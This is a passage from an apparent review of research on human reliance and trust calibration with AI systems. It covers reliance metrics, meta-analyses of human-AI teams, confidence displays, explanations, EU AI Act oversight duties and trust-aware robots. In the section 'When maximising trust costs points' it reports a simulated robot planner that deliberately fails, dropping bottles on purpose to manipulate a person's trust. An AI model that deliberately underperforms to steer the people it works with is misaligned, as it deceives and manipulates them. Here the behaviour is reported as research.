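| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
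| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional view, 56 cases in which the advice changed nothing count as appropriate reliance, and 6 cases in which the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice count as over-reliance. She therefore over-relied in 13 of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 65%. The ratios exclude those 6 cases, so by that measure she gave in to wrong advice in 7 of 14, or 50%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared two studies without noticing which view each had taken might think one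 group was more gullible.

The dominance view has the oddest labels. It classifies switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "over-reliance", though with a beneficial result. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that this view also measures influence with odds ratios instead of proportions, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other two views, even for the same cases.

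The ratios are the best of the three for measuring the effect of advice, because they include only cases where the advice could have helped or harmed. But they require people to answer before seeing the advice, which can change how they respond to it. Twenty of the 22 studies used this two-step procedure at least once, though most people outside the laboratory don't work that way.

The studies also cover a narrow range of situations. Twenty of them tested people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the studies looked at single sessions and tasks with a fixed right answer, where the person can only accept or reject the advice. Raees and Papangelis say generative AI may need different measures. If someone asks a chatbot for a report, keeps half of it and rewrites the rest, there is no single piece of advice to mark as followed or rejected.

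### Following too often, or at the wrong times

A person can lose points by following an AI too often or too rarely, or by following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two kinds of loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They started from a contradiction in earlier research. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI would have done alone, the person seemingly should have followed it more. But researchers who looked at individual decisions often found that people lost most by accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

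Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. In the example there are 38 disagreements. She follows the AI in 25 of them, 18 times rightly and 7 times wrongly, while an ideal decision-maker would follow it in 24. The method then compares four scores:

| Score | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the AI and never following it | 80 |
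| Actual performance | What the person achieved | 81 |
| Best at the same level of reliance | Following the AI in 25 disagreements, but choosing them as well as possible | 93 |
| Benchmark | The best anyone could do with both sets of answers | 94 |

The distance from baseline to benchmark, 14 points here, is the most that combining the two could add. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of it:

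reliance loss = (94 − 93) / 14 = 0.07

discrimination loss = (93 − 81) / 14 = 0.86

The remaining 0.07 is the one point by which she beats the baseline. Almost all her loss comes from choosing the wrong cases. A manager who saw her relative self-reliance of 0.50 might have warned her against trusting the AI too much, but following it less often could gain her only one point unless she also chose the cases better.

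The person who always copies the AI has the reverse result. He follows it in all 38 disagreements, and the best possible score that way is 80, so his reliance loss is 1 and his discrimination loss is 0. Relying on the AI less would not be enough to raise his score. If he followed it in only 24 disagreements, picked at random, he would average about 76. The two losses show where points were lost but not always what would recover them, and Guo and colleagues accept that changing one loss will probably affect the other.

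They reanalysed data from three earlier experiments:

- **Hotel reviews (Lai and Tan, 2019).** People judged whether reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than they were that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment was therefore badly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.
- **Law school admission questions (Bansal and colleagues, 2021).** Here the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the combination beat both. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but they found that this cost very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.
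- **Predictions of re-arrest (Fogliato and colleagues, 2021).** Some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw both together. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The method also scores decisions by what a person could have known instead of by how they turned out. If advice has a 95% chance of being right, and wrongly following it is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a person should follow it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Under both the traditional view and the ratios, she scores worse when she follows advice that turns out to be wrong.

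But it is hard to estimate what the person could have known. The benchmark of 94 assumes that someone could always tell who was right. Suppose the questions are about photographs and the only clue is whether the picture is sharp. The AI is right in 17 of the 20 disagreements over sharp pictures but in only 7 of the 18 over blurred ones. The best rule is to follow the AI only on sharp pictures, which gives 56 + 17 + 11 = 84 right answers. The person's 81 looks quite good by comparison.

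When every case is different, as with written reviews, Guo and colleagues can only set upper and lower limits on the benchmark. The upper limit assumes the right choice is knowable in every case, while the lower limit groups similar cases together. They report the upper limit and say the lower one supports the same conclusions. The upper limit exaggerates how much people could have gained, so the size of the discrimination losses is less certain than their importance relative to reliance losses.

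The method also doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a house price, because it assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, and many would settle on a figure in between. It doesn't show whether a person who follows the AI at the wrong times has misjudged the AI or their own ability.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In the example, the person and the AI together score 81, which beats both 70 and 80. Researchers call this complementary performance or synergy. It is less common than one might expect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in units of standard deviation, using the statistic Hedges' g.

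| Comparison | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People working with AI did better on average than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). It also did worse than the better of the two in tasks where people chose between set options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, it did slightly better (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

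One team's experiments, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks, show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI, but the pooled results can't confirm this hypothesis. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic. When the AI is much better, a person has to follow it nearly every time just to match it, and overruling it when it is right lowers the pair's accuracy.

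A newer analysis by the same researchers gives similar results for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and screen papers and extract the numbers, so the analysis can update automatically as new studies appear. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the two intervals overlap, so the difference doesn't show that human-AI combinations have become worse.

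Automation may have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but call this a sanity check rather than a proper test of reliability. An AI agent from a different model family mostly agreed with the agents that did the work, but different models can make the same mistakes. The loss of 0.35 also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the other experiments didn't report how well the AI did alone. Those other results, more than 90% of the total, can show whether AI helped people but not whether adding people improved on the AI alone.

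Neither analysis proves that organisations should remove people from decisions. Both average over very different tasks and count only what the experimenters scored, usually accuracy, speed or quality. A person may also be involved because the law requires it or because someone has to answer for the result. The averages also don't show whether people followed the AI too much or too little. Showing that would require case-by-case data like the data Guo and colleagues used.

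Designers could also divide the task between the person and the AI in advance, so that people don't have to judge every piece of advice. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but there were too few of them to rule out chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour also had better results, though those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Dividing the work well still requires knowing what the person and the AI are each good at, but designers can find that out once, by testing, instead of leaving each user to guess case by case.

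## Displays, explanations and training that calibrate trust

Unless the work has been divided between user and system in advance, users have to judge case by case whether to follow the system. Designers can help by showing confidence estimates, explaining the system's output, describing its limits, or having users think through the problem before they see its answer. These measures improve calibration only if they help users tell correct output from incorrect output. A measure that makes users follow all advice more often raises trust without improving calibration.

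### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows how likely the system's current output is to be right. An overall reliability figure can't, because it is the same for easy and hard cases.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a decision aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. The aid, based on a neural network, helped the pilots detect and respond to ice, which can make an aircraft stall. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated reading of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

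An AI's accuracy can differ greatly between its more and less confident judgments, which an overall figure doesn't show. In a later experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an AI judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. It was right about 42 of them (84%), including 24 of the 25 on which it was more confident but only 18 of the other 25.

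Suppose a user working alone would get 20 right in each half:

| Rule | More confident half | Less confident half | Total out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Follow it only when it is more confident | 24 | 20 | 44 |

The third rule gives the best result only because this user is more accurate than the AI on the reviews where the AI's confidence is low. If she got only 16 of those right, the rule would give 40 correct answers in total, and she would do better to follow the AI every time.

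This may explain a well-known result from 2020. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict someone's income category with help from an AI. According to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, participants were more likely to trust the AI when it showed confidence above 80% and were more sceptical below 60%, as the designers intended. But Bansal and colleagues report that people and the AI together were 73% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 65% for people alone. Participants may have known when to doubt the AI without having a better answer of their own.

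The form of the advice matters too. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared a status display, which describes the situation, with a command display, which tells the pilot what to do, in icing conditions. Nine pilots used each display, nine had no aid, and all 27 flew 20 simulated approaches. Accurate information from either display improved how pilots handled the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. Pilots can check a description against what the aircraft is doing more easily than they can check an instruction.

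### When the confidence is wrong

A system's confidence is statistically calibrated if, for example, the answers it marks as 80% certain are right 80% of the time. Raw scores from neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores using a separate set of reviews before showing the scores to anyone.

Even a calibrated confidence score may not help users. A system that is right 84% of the time and always displays "84%" is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the number which answers to doubt. To be useful, the score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

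In an experiment presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi and colleagues studied what happens when confidence and correctness don't match. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. They also rated their confidence and how useful the advice was.

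The AI was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%). People in a pilot test averaged about 26%, and guessing would give 20%. The AI's advice counted as calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which happened in eight puzzles. In seven it was miscalibrated, meaning wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. In the other five, its confidence was medium.

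Calibrated advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), compared with 2 points (0 to 4) for miscalibrated advice. The researchers also measured automation bias, defined here as giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and conservatism bias, defined as keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right. Higher numbers are worse on both measures.

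| Type of advice | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Usefulness, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Automation bias is 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice because the two figures describe the same puzzles. Wrong advice is miscalibrated exactly when its confidence is high. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants responded to calibration or just followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice.

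That habit would explain most of the results, and it is worrying in itself because the labels were almost useless as a guide. Apart from the medium-confidence cases, they matched the AI's correctness in eight puzzles and contradicted it in seven. People still used them, as the puzzles were too hard for most participants to check the advice and the label was one of the few clues they had.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed the miscalibration, because they rated calibrated advice as more useful. But the gap was only 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and participants who had solved a puzzle themselves could tell whether the advice was good. The 20-point gain is also larger than we should expect from a real system, because "calibrated" advice in this experiment was never confidently wrong, while a real system with well-calibrated scores still makes some confident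 mistakes. Each condition also used different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so difficulty or learning may have affected the comparison.

However, Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. This is possible if people react too weakly to probabilities, so that exaggeration makes up for their caution. But exaggeration helps only if the AI is usually right when the exaggeration persuades someone. It also gives users a false idea of the AI's reliability, which they may carry over to cases where the AI is weaker.

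### Explanations

An explanation shows the user why the system gave its answer. It might highlight the words in a review that most influenced the system, or set out an argument in a sentence or two. In theory, a user who sees bad reasons will reject the answer.

In many early experiments, people made more accurate decisions when they saw explanations of the AI's recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI alone was more accurate in these experiments than people were, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their scores, whether or not they understand the explanation.

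Suppose an explanation persuades people to follow the AI in an extra 10% of the cases where they disagree with it. If the AI is right in 40 out of 50 such cases, they gain four right answers and lose one. If it is right in 25, the gains and losses cancel out.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, of whom about 100 in each condition passed a screening test and completed the task. Some judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, with an AI that was 84% accurate. Others answered 20 questions from a book for the US law school admission test, with an AI that was 65% accurate. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned bonuses for high scores, but in the review tasks copying the AI was not enough to earn one.

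One group worked without the AI, and another saw its answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, in several forms:

- An explanation of the AI's answer alone.
- Explanations of its two most likely answers, so that the user also saw the case against its advice.
- An "adaptive" version, which added the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low. (It adapted to the AI's confidence and not to the user.)

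In the review tasks, the researchers compared explanations from software with explanations that one of them wrote. For the law school questions, they used only explanations written by people.

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than both people alone and the AI alone in all three tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations written by a person were not significantly better than the software's, so poor explanations don't seem to be the main problem.

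The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but for beer reviews and law school questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. These explanations give only the reasons for the AI's answer, and even a wrong answer usually has some reasons in its favor. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, the software can highlight the praise, and a reader may read no further. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, using the same tone for right and wrong answers.

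Book reviews were the exception. When the AI misjudged one, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, so they may have recognised the AI's mistakes and learned to discount it. The researchers offer this only as one possible reason, but it suggests that explanations help most when users can check the answer themselves.

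As intended, people using the adaptive version agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, but accuracy did not rise significantly. As in the income experiment, doubting the AI helps only people who can find the right answer without it.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law school data suggests that over-reliance may not have been the most harmful error. Explanations can also lead to under-reliance. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which incoherent or irrelevant explanations led people to reject correct advice.

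Language models can write a plausible explanation for any answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The helpful part was the information about confidence, which is consistent with the earlier results on reviews.

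### Telling people about limits

Designers can also tell people in advance where a system tends to fail. This is simpler than a confidence display, since the system doesn't have to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Such a warning should improve specificity if it describes situations users can recognise.

In their skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues varied what people learned before they started. One group received little information. Three other groups saw, respectively, two examples in which the AI was confident, two in which it was unsure, and one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

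The fifth group trusted the AI's individual predictions more than the group with little information did, at about 73 against 67 out of 100, even though one might expect the fifth group to trust the AI least. The gap was still 5.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences such as general propensity to trust AI.

The experiment gives no good evidence that disclosing the weakness changed trust in either direction. The fifth group, which heard the disclosure, had also seen more examples, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of example but heard nothing about altered photographs. That group averaged about 71, and the two-point difference could easily be chance.

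The study also doesn't show a clear gain in calibration. The researchers compared trust with six measures of the AI's performance, and the fifth group differed on only three of them from the group with little information. They describe the differences as inconsistent. The warning may have been hard to use, because participants saw finished predictions and couldn't rotate a photograph to see whether the answer changed. Participants also never learned which predictions were right, which may be why their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

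Warnings about a system's limits are more useful when they give users a sign to look for. The drivers in the Ulm experiment learned that large white surfaces could trigger a safety stop, and a driver can see a white lorry ahead. A general warning that "the system may make mistakes" applies equally to every situation, so it can lower trust but can't improve its resolution or specificity.

### Training on what a system can do

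Training can go beyond warnings by teaching people what the system does well and letting them practise handling its failures. Even basic information, such as how reliable a system is, can correct undertrust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues of an aid for telling friend from foe in combat. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted and relied on it more than people who didn't.

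In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) studied how 56 people in a simulator trusted two automated driving systems, one more capable than the other. People trusted the automation more once they knew what it could and couldn't do. With that knowledge, they trusted the two systems about equally on average.

This looks like poor resolution if the better system deserved more trust. But people may have taken the question to be whether the system would do what they had been told it could do. In that sense, a system that works reliably on motorways and nowhere else may deserve as much trust as one that works everywhere. To show that the knowledge improved calibration, researchers would need to know whether drivers relied on each system in the situations it could handle and took over in the others.

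Training also goes out of date. A software update can remove an old weakness or introduce a new one, and a user who learned the old limits will then misjudge when to rely on the system. People may also forget failures they seldom see. A live display avoids both problems if the system can detect its own weakness. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty had detected the loss of its signal, but the officers didn't understand what the small abbreviations on its screen implied, so they needed training as well as a better display.

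### Making people think first

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. People who see the system's advice first may look only for reasons to accept it. Studying the case beforehand gives them a reason to question advice that contradicts their own answer.

Researchers call steps of this kind "cognitive forcing". Ventura and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, as evidence that these steps reduce over-reliance and can improve joint performance even when the AI gives explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose designs by customer preference would therefore probably reject the designs that best reduce over-reliance.

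Another drawback of making people answer before they see the AI's answer is the time it takes. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a review took about 17 seconds and a law school question about a minute. Someone who might otherwise have accepted the AI's answer at a glance has to spend that time on every case, or about 14 minutes for 50 reviews. People in a hurry may also enter any answer just to see the AI's, and then they lose the benefit of answering first as well as the time.

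Asking users for a first answer only when the AI is unsure would slow them down less often. In the review experiment, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews where it was less confident, so a designer could cover those seven without slowing people down on the other 25. This would miss the eighth mistake, which the AI made with high confidence. Users would also soon learn that the AI withholds its answer only when it is unsure, and might relax even more when it shows one immediately.

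Answering before seeing an AI's advice doesn't fully protect people from following bad advice. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, everyone answered each puzzle alone before seeing the advice, but they still gave up right answers more readily when the AI was confidently wrong. In the re-arrest study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who predicted first were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. A first answer gives people something to compare with the advice, but they still have to decide which is better.

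### Human-likeness, fluency and brands

A friendly face, a warm voice, polished writing or a famous name can raise trust in a system without making it more reliable or giving users any information about its capability.

They work because they are often useful clues elsewhere. Among people, someone who explains a subject fluently usually knows more about it than someone who stumbles. Such a clue is informative only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones:

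odds that the answer is right, given the clue = odds before × (how often right answers have the clue ÷ how often wrong answers have it)

Suppose a human adviser and a language model are each right 80% of the time. The adviser speaks fluently in 90% of his right answers and 30% of his wrong ones, so 92% of his fluent answers are right. The model writes fluently in 99% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, so its fluency doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. Someone who judges the model as she would judge the adviser will be 92% confident in its fluent answers, though only 80% of them are right.

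Human-like appearance causes a similar mistake. In the meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, how human an AI seemed was one predictor of how much people trusted it. We can expect a person who describes a street scene in detail to also notice a child stepping into the road. Users may assume the same of a machine with a human voice, although its abilities can vary far more from task to task.

Brand reputation is harder to dismiss because it contains some information. A company with a long record of safe products has shown that it can build them, and it has a reputation to lose. But that reputation reflects the whole company over many years, and the user needs to know about the current version of one function. A carmaker's excellent record in crash tests, for example, is weak evidence that its driving software recognises a stationary lorry. Trust based on the brand therefore tends to lack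 specificity, and one widely reported failure can lower trust in the company's sound products too.

Such features can help when people undertrust a good system, because a friendlier design may persuade them to try it and learn from its performance. But the same design would raise trust in a bad system just as much, so it can't help people tell good systems from bad ones.

### What the EU AI Act asks of designers

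The EU's AI Act turns part of this research into law. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

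Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

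The part of Article 14 on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias. It doesn't limit how often users may accept wrong output or prescribe a confidence display, an explanation or a test with users. A provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the manual, but people who know about the bias may still lack the time or evidence to catch a particular mistake. The general duty to make oversight effective is more demanding. A provider could support a claim to have met it with an experiment that counts how often users accept right and wrong output.

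These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

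| Type of system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | Not directly; those laws are to adopt corresponding requirements in due course |

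The Omnibus also relaxed a duty that affects training. The Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a recruitment system to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting Article 14.

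## Systems that estimate a user's trust and respond to it

A confidence display shows the same figure to a user who trusts the system too much and to one who trusts it too little. Some researchers have instead built systems that estimate how much a particular user trusts them and adjust their behavior to match. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's action affects the user, and the user's response feeds into the next estimate.

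### The four steps of the loop

To run such a loop, the hospital robot would first estimate how much a nurse trusts it from her ratings, sensor readings or her behaviour, all of which can also reflect things other than trust. It would also need a model of how trust changes, such as the Beta model, and one model doesn't suit everyone. When Williams and colleagues fitted a single model to all their participants, its worst errors were larger than those of models fitted to individuals or to groups with similar responses.

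Next, the robot has to estimate its own chance of completing this trip. In most experiments the researchers set this figure, but a robot in a real hospital has to work it out, and its estimate is most likely to be wrong in situations its designers didn't foresee. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* that no known method guarantees an accurate self-assessment. If the robot overestimates its chance of success, the loop will lead the nurse to overtrust it.

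The third step is to compare the two estimates, which requires a common scale and a threshold for acting. The difference between the estimates has a larger error than either one alone. If each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10. A robot that acted on every gap above 0.07 would then act on almost half its trips with a nurse whose trust was exactly right.

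Finally, the robot acts on the gap, perhaps by warning the nurse, asking for help or choosing an easier job. The action has to move her trust in the right direction and by about the right amount. It can also make the next estimate of her trust less accurate, because a nurse who steps in when the robot tells her to looks the same as one who steps in because she distrusts it.

### A robot that plans around trust

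Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, made trust part of a robot's planning. Their robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, a person can leave it alone or step in and move the object by hand. The outcome earns the team points:

| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
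|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving it to the robot pays if its chance of success is above | 0% | 67% | 75% |

The last row comes from the threshold for relying on a system, L / (G + L), which is 9 / (3 + 9) = 75% for the glass. The bottles are sealed, so nothing is lost if the robot tries one and fails.

The planning method is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which chooses a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. In this "trust-POMDP" the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The software keeps a probability for each level and updates them after every move, using two models. One describes how trust changes:

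new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation

The values of a and b depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in. The other model predicts what the person will do. It converts trust into the chance of success that the person expects for that object, and works out R, the average number of points they would expect from leaving it to the robot. Then:

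chance of leaving it to the robot = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))

Someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass has an R of −3 and leaves the robot alone 5% of the time. At 75%, R is 0 and they leave it alone half the time. At 90%, R is 1.8 and they leave it alone 86% of the time.

The planner looks for the strategy with the highest expected point total. A move can therefore be worth making for the points it earns, for what it reveals about the person's trust, or for how it changes that trust.

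Chen and colleagues estimated both models using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each move. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, with larger falls when it had been high. The evidence that trust affected people's decisions was weaker. A version of the second model that ignored trust fitted almost as well despite having fewer parameters, with a log-likelihood of −156.4 compared with −153.4 (higher is better).

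### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the trust-POMDP with a "myopic" planner, which ignored trust and prioritized the most valuable objects, so it started with the glass. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The robot always succeeded in both conditions. The online experiment again used videos, with 201 participants, and 20 people worked with a real arm in the laboratory experiment.

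Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points in both experiments. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than with the myopic robot. In the laboratory, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-POMDP robot did better largely because it reached for the risky objects after people had seen it succeed with safe ones.

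The robot never failed, so every intervention was a mistake, and the experiments tested only whether the robot could overcome undertrust. They also don't show that the robot needed to estimate trust. A fixed rule of moving the bottles first might have worked just as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

A related method produced a smaller difference in a driving simulator. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had a simulated car choose its route based partly on how pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks along the way would affect the driver's trust. The car had to visit certain junctions without letting trust fall to the bottom of a seven-point scale, and to finish with at least an even chance that trust was 6 or higher. In a study with 21 drivers, 85% of the trust-aware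 drives met these conditions, compared with 77.5% of drives along the shortest route, a difference of about three drives. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware drives and 4.39 on the shortest route. Yu and colleagues report no significance test. Their conditions also required high trust whether or not it was warranted.

### When maximising trust costs points

Chen and colleagues tested their planner with a less capable robot only in simulation, using their models in place of people. They gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so letting it try to move the glass would earn 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average. They also cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail on purpose.

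The resulting plan starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is probably already low, and the robot does not need to lower it. If the person lets the robot take the can, their trust is probably high. In that case, the robot deliberately drops all three bottles to lower that trust before reaching for the glass, so the person is more likely to step in.

Dropping the bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, while the expected loss from the glass is 7.8 points. Dropping them is therefore worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. With the original reward of 1 point a bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points, which may be why the researchers lowered the reward.

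Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, while a plan that maximised trust averaged −1.65. This is the evidence for the paper's finding that maximising trust does not always maximise performance. It is unsurprising that a plan designed to maximise points beat one designed for something else, since both ran in the same model. The size of the gap depends on how well that model represents people, and the researchers did not test either plan on real participants. The finding makes sense even without the simulation, because persuading someone to leave a glass to a robot that is likely to break it will usually result in a broken glass.

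### Cues that appear only when needed

The trust-POMDP needs a detailed model of how people respond. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, a 2020 paper by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, describes a method that needs much less because it never assigns trust a numerical value. The method assumes that a user who hands a task to the system trusts it more than she trusts herself, in line with Lee and Moray's findings. It counts this choice as a sign of overtrust if the system is worse at the task than she is, and counts doing the task by hand as a sign of undertrust if the system is better.

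Participants in the experiment flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint they chose whether to look for potholes themselves or use an automatic inspection. The automation was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% once a thunderstorm began. People inspecting by hand during the storm were right about 86% of the time. A gauge showed the automation's current reliability throughout. In four of the five groups, a cue appeared during the storm when a participant chose the automation and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

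| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

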